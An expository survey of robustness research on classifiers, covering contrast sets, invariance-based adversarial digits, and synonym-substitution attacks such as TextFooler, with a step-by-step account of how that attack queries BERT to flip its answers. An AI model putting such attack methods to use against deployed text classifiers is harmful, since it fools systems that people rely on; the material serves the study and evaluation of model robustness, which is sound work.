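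The parser gave 166 right answers across 150 pairs. Placing those answers at random would make about 46 pairs fully right, but the parser had only 26. For the ROPES model, random placement would give a consistency of about 16%, close to its actual 17.6%. Johnson and Marasović express this comparison as relative consistency, the probability that random placement would give no more fully right pairs than the model had. It is close to 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model. The parser's errors come from ignoring the edited words, while the ROPES model's errors come mostly from the difficulty of the task.

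A model can also improve in both accuracy and consistency and still score lower on relative consistency. Among 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 pairs with both answers right has a relative consistency of 93.0%, because chance would give about 42 such pairs. A model with 150 right answers and 55 such pairs scores only 37.1%, because chance would give about 56. The second model is better to use, but its right answers come in pairs slightly less often than chance would predict. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue of real data.

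### How people did on the same edits

A model could score lower on edited examples because the edits are harder or their labels less reliable. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using at least 100 original examples and one edit of each. Nobody answered examples they had written.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
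|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

People did as well on the edited IMDb reviews as on the originals, so difficulty doesn't explain the model's drop there. On Quoref, people lost almost half as many points as the model did, so a good part of the model's drop could come from harder questions. Some Quoref edits do look harder, such as changing a question about a person's name into one about the name of that person's father.

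The people in the check were experts in the field who knew what the edits were for, and 100 examples per dataset is a small sample. The check also left out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, the three datasets with the largest drops.

A few of the new labels are doubtful. A BoolQ passage about the film *The Fate of the Furious* mentions plans for a ninth and a tenth film. The edited question asks whether this film is "the first of multiple movies", and the gold label is yes, though the passage implies that it was the eighth in its series. A model that answers no is marked wrong, even though that answer is defensible.

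### Why the drop is not a failure of adversarial robustness

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. "Almost" is fair because both methods make a small change to a real example, and a model fails either test when its prediction for the changed example is wrong (f(x′) ≠ O(x′)).

Robust accuracy is measured only on the points in S(x), which all share the pivot's gold label. A contrast edit that changes the gold label is outside S(x), so a model's answer to it cannot affect its robust accuracy around the pivot. Two invented classifiers show how much robust accuracy and performance on contrast sets can differ.

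Suppose there are only two possible labels and 100 pivots, each with one edit that flips the gold label. An attacker may append one meaningless token, such as a stray symbol, to any text. People ignore the token, so the gold label stays the same.

Classifier A uses only the opening clause of a text, and none of the edits change that clause, so it gives each edit the same label as its pivot. It gets 90 pivots right and all 90 of their edits wrong. For the 10 pivots it gets wrong, the unchanged label is right for the edit. It therefore never gets both members of a pair right. The attacker's token comes after the opening clause and has no effect, so all 90 correct pivots stay correct under the attack.

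Classifier B uses the whole content, but any appended token flips its answer. It gets 90 pivots and 88 edits right, and both right in 80 pairs. The attacker can flip all 90 of its correct answers on the pivots.

| | Pivots right | Edits right | Contrast consistency | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 88 | 80 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, and the other measures rank them in opposite orders. A's accuracy drops 80 points on the edits because A is over-invariant. The drop can't be a failure of robustness against this attacker, because A's robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, the highest value it could have. B's accuracy hardly drops on the edits, but B is over-sensitive at every pivot.

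The attacker could also start from the edits. A would then be right on the same 10 edits before and after the attack, so its whole loss would come from moving to new examples. B would go from 88 correct edits to 0.

The two classifiers need different repairs. Adversarial training would not help A, because the attacked copies of its training examples keep their opening clauses, so A could still classify them without using the rest of the text. Training on pairs like the contrast edits would push A to use the rest, because the opening clause would no longer predict the label. Such pairs would not fix B's problem with the stray token unless some of them contained one.

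Some researchers use "robustness" more loosely, for any ability to cope with changed inputs. Johnson and Marasović introduce contrast consistency as "a robustness measurement" in this sense, and A's drop would then count as a robustness failure. But the drop does not imply that an attacker could easily fool A, or that a defence against attackers would help it.

Real models are less extreme, but they can show the same trade-off. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on natural language inference, then trained it again with words randomly swapped for synonyms to make it insensitive to such swaps. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of an antonym attack, which swaps one word for its opposite and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same, rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym figure fell from 31.2% to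 10% and the antonym figure rose from 56% to 67%. In an example from a related task, BERT still judged two questions to be duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, after "difference" in one of them was replaced with "sameness".

The antonym attack is not a contrast set, because it searches against the model, and an antonym does not always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues left out pairs where neither sentence bore on the other, because an antonym often wouldn't change the answer for those. The result still supports the point of the invented example, since the training that reduced over-sensitivity increased over-invariance. The trade-off can be avoided, however. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to keep its internal representations of synonym versions close to the original and push those of antonym versions away, the antonym attack's success rate fell to about 34% and the synonym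 attack's to about 26%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 84%. Both attacks succeeded less often than after normal training, though the synonym attack succeeded more often than after synonym training.

### Objections to reading the drop as a wrong boundary

If the drop in performance doesn't reflect a lack of robustness, it should be evidence that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place. This assumes the edits are a fair sample of nearby examples, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

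Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges, but some of their DROP edits added reasoning steps to questions about history and census passages, which originally needed fewer steps than the questions about American football. They argue in effect that the extra steps were not new, because they followed patterns common in the training data. Their breakdown of 100 edits gives little support to the objection that the added steps caused the drop in scores. MTMSN scored 67.5 on the questions with added steps, 53.2 where the edit reversed part of the meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest") and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. Leaving out the questions with added steps would lower the average to about 51. The breakdown does not include scores on the matching originals, though, so the order-of-events questions may have been harder before anyone edited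 them.

Other edits keep the gold label. In MATRES, a pivot says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once NASA had picked her as an astronaut. One edit moves the clause about being picked to the front, which doesn't change the order of the two events in time. A model that changes its answer there is over-sensitive, not over-invariant. Some DROP edits also only swap the order in which a question mentions two events, so the lowest score in the breakdown may mix the two errors. The definition allows such edits because under it the labels only typically differ. But a drop in score on MATRES, DROP or Quoref doesn't identify which error the model made. The IMDb and parsing edits all change the answer, so those results are easier to interpret.

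The experts may also have chosen edits they expected to fool models. They knew the published weaknesses of language models, and the rules allowed a few trial runs. This would make the drops larger than on a neutral sample of nearby examples. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) offers a partial check. It breaks a question into reasoning steps, alters the steps with a program and generates a new question, so nobody picks individual edits. On DROP, the TASE model fell from 83.5 to 54.8, close to MTMSN's fall from 79.9 to 54.2 on the expert-written set. On another dataset, a model fell from 50.2 to 20.4. Some of the generated questions are bad, which accounts for part of these falls, and the program's designers still chose the kinds of alteration. These results make it less likely that hand-picked edits enlarged the drops, but they don't rule it out.

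These objections mostly concern the size of the drop and do less to weaken the evidence from individual failures. If an edited example's gold label is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model's boundary is in the wrong place at that point, whatever the editor's motives.

### Passing a contrast set

Passing a contrast set is much weaker evidence than failing one. Nobody can label every input near a pivot, so a model may get the sampled points right and others nearby wrong. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", and that the same is true of ordinary and adversarial test sets. Measured consistency is therefore an upper bound on how often the model agrees with people throughout the neighbourhood, much as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound from contrast sets is probably looser, because an attack searches for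 the worst point, while an expert writes one or a few plausible ones.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no pixel change within a given limit will make a model err. No such proof, called a certificate, is available for contrast sets, because it would require a precise description of the allowed inputs and a known correct answer for each. In a contrast set, experts judge which inputs are close enough to count, and people label them one at a time.

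The edited review replaced "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". A model that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words could pass by getting both versions right and still misjudge "I wanted to love this movie". More edits per pivot would make the test harder to pass, but IMDb and four of the other datasets have only one edit for each.

Gardner and colleagues go beyond their own limit when they take the high consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM to suggest that existing models already capture the targeted phenomena relatively well. The results show only that BERT got both versions of a review right in 77.8% of the IMDb pairs, and RoBERTa got both versions of a claim right in 78.8% of the PERSPECTRUM pairs.

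## Handwritten digits altered until people see a different number

Distances between images are easy to measure, unlike distances between texts, so researchers can check whether an edit that changes the gold label lies within the radius at which a robust classifier keeps its answer. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020 with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They altered digits until people read a different number, without using the classifiers they later tested. Classifiers built to resist pixel attacks gave the new number less often than an undefended classifier did.

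### Two kinds of error inside one radius

Tramèr and colleagues add a distance limit ε to the definitions of over-sensitivity and over-invariance. Both definitions start from a pivot x that the classifier f labels correctly. A sensitivity adversarial example is any image x* within ε of x that f labels differently from x. An invariance adversarial example is an image within ε of x that f still gives the same label, although people now read it as a different digit.

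The definition of a sensitivity example does not include human judgment. It relies on the assumption that no change within ε alters the gold label, which would rule out invariance examples within that radius. If the assumption is false, both errors can occur there, and robust accuracy becomes misleading because it counts the old label as correct for an image that people now read differently.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced invariance examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), with no limit on the distance between the original and altered images. They built a network that can run backwards from its output to an image, then combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

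They also observed that without a limit, the same picture can be an example of either error. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dog "goose". The network is over-sensitive if the pivot is a photograph of a dog, and over-invariant if the pivot is a photograph of a goose.

### Building the edits

A program cannot consult O, so Tramèr and colleagues had theirs borrow from images with known labels. For sparse edits, which are small in the number of pixels they change, it works as follows:

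1. Collect the training images whose label differs from the pivot's, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make many copies of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% or resizing it up to 50%. None of this should change which digit it shows.
3. Find the copy that differs from the pivot in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
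5. Apply every combination of clusters to the pivot. Score each result with an image generator trained to produce digits, which estimates how plausible the result is as the new digit, and keep a plausible one.

In one case the pivot is an 8 and the nearest copy is a 3. The differing pixels form three clusters, which can be combined in eight ways. Changing one cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, and another only adds pixels at the bottom. Dropping unneeded clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

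For edits under the max norm, the program picks a copy of a suitable target digit (a 7 or a 4 if the pivot is a 1) and moves each pixel of the pivot towards it as far as ε allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

The image generator is itself a model, but no step uses the outputs of the classifiers under test, so the edits are model-agnostic. The same set can test every classifier, which reduces the number of human labels needed. The set resembles a contrast set, but a program makes most of the edits and the distance between the original and edited images is measured numerically.

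### What forty people read

Each of 40 people labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 original digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The table gives the share of edits that changed the label people gave.

| Kind of edit | New label |
|---|---|
| Sparse, by program | 55% |
| Max norm 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Max norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
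| Max norm 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Max norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that, with a threshold of 70% agreement, the label changed on 55 sparse edits, stayed the same on 34 and was unclear on 18. These counts add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues, in the 2019 version of the same study, give 48, 34 and 18 in the text but 55% in a table. For the edits at 0.3, their text gives 14 changed labels and their table gives 21%. The higher numbers may include every image whose most common label was new, whether or not 70% of people agreed on it. With either number, about half of the sparse edits changed the label.

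At a radius of 0.4, hand editing changed the label more than twice as often as the program did. The program therefore missed many possible changes, and its success rates are a lower bound on the share of digits that can be turned into a different one. At 0.3, even hand editing succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

### How often classifiers gave the new number

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the edits that had changed people's answer. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people.

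| Classifier | Sparse edits | Max norm 0.3 | Max norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against sparse changes | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, max norm 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

ABS and Binary-ABS are two related defences designed for MNIST. An asterisk means that the edits go beyond what the defence was meant to withstand. For example, the network with adversarial training at max norm 0.3 was never meant to resist sparse edits, in which a pixel can go from black to white. Its 56% is still evidence about the network's boundary, because people read a new digit in these images and the network often did not, but it does not show that an attack broke the defence.

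Only about 21 edits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4 changed the label, so the samples are small. The comparison on sparse edits also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues list 54% for their undefended baseline on these edits and the same scores as above for the five defended classifiers. ABS and the network trained at max norm 0.3 did no worse than that baseline.

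A further experiment is more convincing because it varies only the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained one network design adversarially at several radii, and the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's less often as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

This over-invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 kept the old answer on edits of 0.3 and above more often than an undefended network did. Resistance to ordinary attacks does not extend beyond that radius. A network trained at 0.3 got 92% of digits right under attack at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

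### A guarantee of 87% and a score of 12%

Another research group had built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at max norm 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of the program's edits at 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answer. It gave the old label 96% of the time, and its label matched people's answer 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made edits, its label matched people's answer only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

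We would expect these scores from a classifier that never changes its answer after an edit. The program's edits changed the label in 37% of cases, so an unchanged answer is right in the other 63%. The hand-made edits changed it in 88%, so an unchanged answer is right in 12%. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that the answer is still right.

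If 88% of digits can become another digit within a distance of 0.4, and the classifier's answer is provably constant within that distance for 87% of all digits, then both must be true of at least 75%. The classifier is wrong somewhere within that distance for each of those digits, so it can agree with people throughout for at most about 25% of digits. This estimate rests on only 50 hand-edited images.

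### Why no single radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than every image with a different label. If this fails for any image, there is distance-label misalignment.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly invisible change to the whole picture has a Euclidean length of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry has a length of only 23.2. By this distance, the original is closer to the strawberry picture than to its own near-copy. (They concede that the photograph's label is debatable, because it shows two objects.)

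Now suppose we want to train a classifier to give a constant answer within some radius ε of the tennis ball picture x.

1. Let ε* be the length of the smallest change that gives x a new label, and let x₂ be the image it produces. In this example, suppose that x₂ is the strawberry picture, so ε* = 23.2.
2. Because of the misalignment, there is an image x₁ with the old label that is farther away than x₂. Here it is the near-copy, at 24.3.
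3. If ε is at most ε*, say 23, the training does not constrain the answer at x₁. The classifier may label the near-copy as something else, which is over-sensitivity.
4. If ε is larger than ε*, say 24, and the training succeeds, the classifier labels x₂ "tennis ball", which is over-invariance.

Over-invariance is certain at a large radius if the training works, but over-sensitivity is only possible at a small radius, since the classifier could still get x₁ right for other reasons. The argument shows that a constant answer within a fixed radius is the wrong goal when the distance is misaligned. It does not show that every classifier has to make one of the errors, because a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither.

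A perfectly aligned distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If we had such a distance for digits, we could keep one labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. By the definition of alignment, the kept image with the correct label is closer than the other nine, so this method would never err. Conversely, if we had a perfect classifier, we could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that are aligned much more often than pixel distances are.

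### What depends on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. A radius of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 typically used for CIFAR-10. Comparing images pixel by pixel to find the nearest one also makes more sense for aligned digits than for photographs.

A classifier can be robust within a large radius on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are close to black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most changes smaller than 0.5 per pixel don't affect it, so it is highly robust. But people can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, and the classifier's first step erases it. A picture that people read as a 4 can therefore become identical to a 1 after that step.

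Tramèr and colleagues suggest why an over-invariant classifier does well on ordinary test images. MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, so even an endless supply of such images might never include the altered ones.

The cleaned data also contain cues that predict the label but are too hard to erase. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and remains so under changes of up to 0.4. These cues are the opposite of the fragile patterns that may explain ordinary adversarial examples.

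In a small invented task, the true label is the sign of a number that is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number is always +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label about 95% of the time in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second number matches the original label about 95% of the time, even if an attacker may change each number by up to 0.99. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

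If we know the second number is irrelevant, we can randomise it during training to force the classifier to use the first. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits as well as perturbing their pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large perturbation radii still did worse than an undefended network.

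### Later tests on digits and photographs

Adversarial training also reduced agreement with people in a separate experiment on MNIST. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used the 100 images that Tramèr's group had edited by hand. An undefended network's labels matched people's on 80.0% of the images, and a network of the same design matched them on 57.9% after adversarial training.

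They then trained a network on pixel attacks and 500 of the program's label-changing edits together. It scored 71.0% on the hand-made edits and 79.0% under pixel attack, where the undefended network scored 0%. As with the text classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on both synonyms and antonyms, training on both kinds of change reduced the trade-off, though here it did not remove it. Ten people had to relabel the 500 edits, because the program's labels were unreliable and training on them made the networks much worse.

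Small changes to photographs can alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people ImageNet pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Random changes with a Euclidean length of 30 hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same length computed on an adversarially trained network made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time probably does not explain it.

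This is strong evidence of misalignment in photographs, because two changes of equal size can have opposite effects on the gold label. Gaziv and colleagues computed the changes to alter a network's answer, and people's answers changed too, so this is not evidence of over-invariance.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of these, their best network and most of the human raters gave the same new answer. Robust accuracy counts these answers as errors, so a network with a perfect score would have to be over-invariant on these pictures. Leaving out all the pictures with an ill-fitting label raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The only human raters were three members of the research team, so the exact share is uncertain.

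In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of 8/255 as too faint to alter the label, but expect conflicts with the original label at 16/255. At that radius, an altered frog can look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the network to label it "frog". When they raised the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, one method's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.12% to 64.93%.

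Conflicting labels may not be the whole cause, because larger radii are also harder to fit. With another method, the network trained at 16/255 was less accurate under attack at that radius than the one trained at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues propose a training method that uses a learned measure of visual similarity to find changes that keep the label, and lets the network's answer shift partly on changes that probably alter it. They report better results than earlier methods at both radii. But the training uses the network's own answer in place of human judgement, so it could reinforce the network's mistakes.

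The evidence that robust photograph classifiers are over-invariant is less direct. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would change the network's confidence. The final picture looked like the terrier, but the network still labelled it "goose" with high confidence. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, final pictures like this one differed from the target photograph by an average of 0.046 at the most altered pixel. Such a picture is therefore the target photograph with an ordinary adversarial perturbation added.

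They also mixed the starting photograph with pairs of these final pictures and measured the network's average confidence in the starting label. For ResNet-50, it was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.83 with adversarial training, which suggests that adversarial training made the network more invariant. For DeiT-S, a transformer, it fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Some of the mixtures are mostly the starting photograph, so the starting label is correct for those. The averages therefore measure how far the network's answer extends, but not how often it is wrong.

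*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines large changes to an input that leave a network's answer the same, and notes that existing methods for measuring human perception had not been applied to them.

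## Word substitutions meant to keep a text's meaning

Because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a text, attacks on text classifiers often swap words for near-synonyms, assuming that the gold label will stay the same. TextFooler, an attack Jin and colleagues published in 2019, cut BERT's accuracy on single film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. Later researchers asked people to check the altered texts and found that many no longer had their original meaning, and that in some cases the model's new answer was right.

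### How TextFooler chooses its substitutions

TextFooler submits texts to a model and uses the label and confidence scores the model returns, so it does not need access to the model's internals.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label. Rank the words by this score and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
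2. For the top-ranked word, find up to 50 near-synonyms. These come from a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. The table's makers adjusted it to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Use a separate language model to score how similar the new sentence is to the old one, and discard candidates below a threshold.
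5. Submit the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the substitution that lowers the model's confidence most and repeat from step 2 with the next word.

On film-review sentences, which average 20 words, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words and queried BERT 166 times per sentence. On whole IMDb reviews, it changed only 6.1% of the words but queried BERT 1,134 times per review.

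The ranking in step 1 makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%. On SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, it fell to 59.2% with random words and to 4.0% with ranked ones.

The altered texts are also fairly specific to the model under attack. When a set of altered IMDb reviews fooled one of three classifiers, the other two still got 75% to 90% of them right. Altered SNLI examples transferred more often, and the other classifiers got 49% to 68% of them right.

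### When the model is right and still counts as fooled

TextFooler counts an altered text x′ as a success if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the similarity between x and x′ is above a threshold. Neither condition involves the gold label O(x′). If O(x′) is still the old label, the model is over-sensitive. But if the substitution changed the gold label, the new answer may be right, and in a task with only two labels it must be, because there is only one label to switch to.

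In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which the premise makes true. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer shows whether the hypothesis is true, and the correct label becomes neutral. A model that switches to neutral is then correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

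Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that researchers should check separately whether the correct label is still the same after a substitution, and that only people can do this. Without that check, an attacker could claim to have fooled any sentiment classifier by changing "amazing" to "awful". Subtler swaps can also reverse a judgement, as when "good" becomes "tolerable".

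An adversarial search makes the problem worse because it looks for substitutions that change the model's answer. Suppose a model always agrees with people, and an attacker can try 200 substitutions on each sentence. If each has an independent 1% chance of changing the gold label, the probability that at least one of them changes it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attacker will find any such substitution, because the model's answer changes only when the gold label does. The attack would therefore succeed on about 87% of sentences, even though the model never makes a mistake.

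Models do make mistakes on genuine synonyms, so only some of the reported successes come from substitutions that changed the text's meaning. Jin and colleagues had two human judges label the original and altered texts for each task. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on film-review sentences and 85% of the time on SNLI.

Taken at face value, these figures change BERT's measured accuracy only modestly. The attack fooled BERT on about 745 of every 1,000 film-review sentences. If the correct label had really changed for 8% of those, BERT would have been right on about 60 more, raising its accuracy from 11.5% to about 17.5%. This is a rough estimate, because the altered reviews in the human check came from an attack on a different, weaker classifier.

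### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Jin's group had also asked judges whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues considered this question too lenient, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. They showed paid online workers both versions side by side and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset.

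TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier method that chooses substitutions with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed 4, meaning "agree", as the minimum for an acceptable attack. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular answer.

An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "they does" and "I can't compares". Workers shown a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences could tell them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

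A low score for meaning preservation does not show that the gold label changed. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which changes the meaning but does not make the phrase negative. A substitution can also change the label while keeping the meaning, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English.

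Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks on BERT in full, which give some idea of how often the correct label changed. TextFooler succeeded in nine. In one, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and in another, a "powerful" story became a "pompous" one. BERT switched from positive to negative both times, and many readers would agree with it. A third case is less clear. "Hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT switched to positive with 99.8% confidence. Two or three out of nine is much more than 8%, though nine sentences are too few for a good estimate.

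### What happened under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its filters. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words, where Jin's group had used 0.7 (Morris's group gives the original value as 0.5), and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences. They chose both thresholds from people's ratings of word pairs and altered passages. They also rejected any substitution that added a grammatical error. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT.

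| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

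MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset with more varied sources than SNLI. Workers' accuracy at spotting the altered sentences also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the strict filters probably removed many harmless substitutions too, because they rely on language models' similarity scores, which don't match human judgement exactly. The remaining success rates are therefore a low estimate of how often a harmless substitution could fool BERT. They also cover only single-word swaps, so they don't show how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

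The successful attacks that survived the filters are good evidence of over-sensitivity. In one, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

The filter on word similarity caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Without it, the rate on the five datasets rose to between 53% and 87%. Without the sentence filter, the rate rose to between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points.

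The choice of filters can also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin's group reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but the difference came from TextFooler's looser filters, not from a better search method. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on film-review sentences with the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, although it needed far more queries. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under the original filters, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

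### What people rejected in Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a larger human check for *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and had people filter the results to make a benchmark. In their summary, they report that around 90% of the examples from most existing attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled the human labellers, but their more detailed figures show that people rejected a much smaller share.

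Examples from attacks that change single words went through two automatic filters before people judged them. The first kept only examples that fooled all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models). The second removed any example with more than 15% of its words changed. Together, the filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, depending on the task. People rejected a further 10% to 14%, which was 53% to 71% of the examples they saw. The 90% figure therefore includes many examples that no person judged, some of which were removed only because they fooled one model and not another.

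Five workers labelled each example that reached them, and Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four workers agreed on its original label. Most rejected examples had too little agreement among the workers, but in roughly 18% to 31% of the examples the workers saw, they agreed on a new label.

For TextFooler's attacks on the sentiment task, this share was about 21%. The task has only two labels and the attack flipped the models' answers, so the models agreed with people on all of these examples, even though they were counted as successful attacks.

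The 21% cannot be generalized to everything TextFooler generates. The first automatic filter probably favoured examples whose gold label had changed, because several good models are likely to change their answers together on those. Some of the disagreement would also have occurred without any attack. The same workers labelled 100 unaltered examples from each task, and their majority answer matched the official label on only 85% to 95% of them.

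Some doubtful examples passed the human check. In one pair, both questions ask which people you have never met have most influenced your life. The attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in one of them. The gold label is still "equivalent", so a model that predicts "not equivalent" is marked wrong.

The finished test set has 4,978 examples. Of these, 2,546 have altered words, and 1,685 have altered sentence structure or distracting additions such as a random web address. The other 747 are "human-crafted". Some come from templates, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", and people wrote others to fool a model. The human-crafted examples and the distracting additions did not go through the human check.

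DeBERTa, the best of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, scored 60.9% on average, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks. It scored 63% to 75% on the different kinds of word substitution, but only 22.8% on examples people had written to fool a model. The average combines quite different tests, so it is a poor measure of sensitivity to synonyms.

### Scoring meaning without people

Human checks are slow and expensive, so some competitions score attacks automatically. In a 2024 task at the CheckThat! Lab, participants altered news articles, propaganda, rumours and factual claims to fool three classifiers. The organisers scored each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

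score = (1 if the label changed, otherwise 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

Both similarities run from 0 to 1. Similarity of meaning is measured by BLEURT, an automatic metric, and character similarity is 1 minus the share of characters that have to change. Deleting "not " from a text of 200 characters lowers character similarity by only 0.02, so the score relies almost entirely on BLEURT to penalize a reversed meaning. No part of the score checks whether the gold label is still correct.

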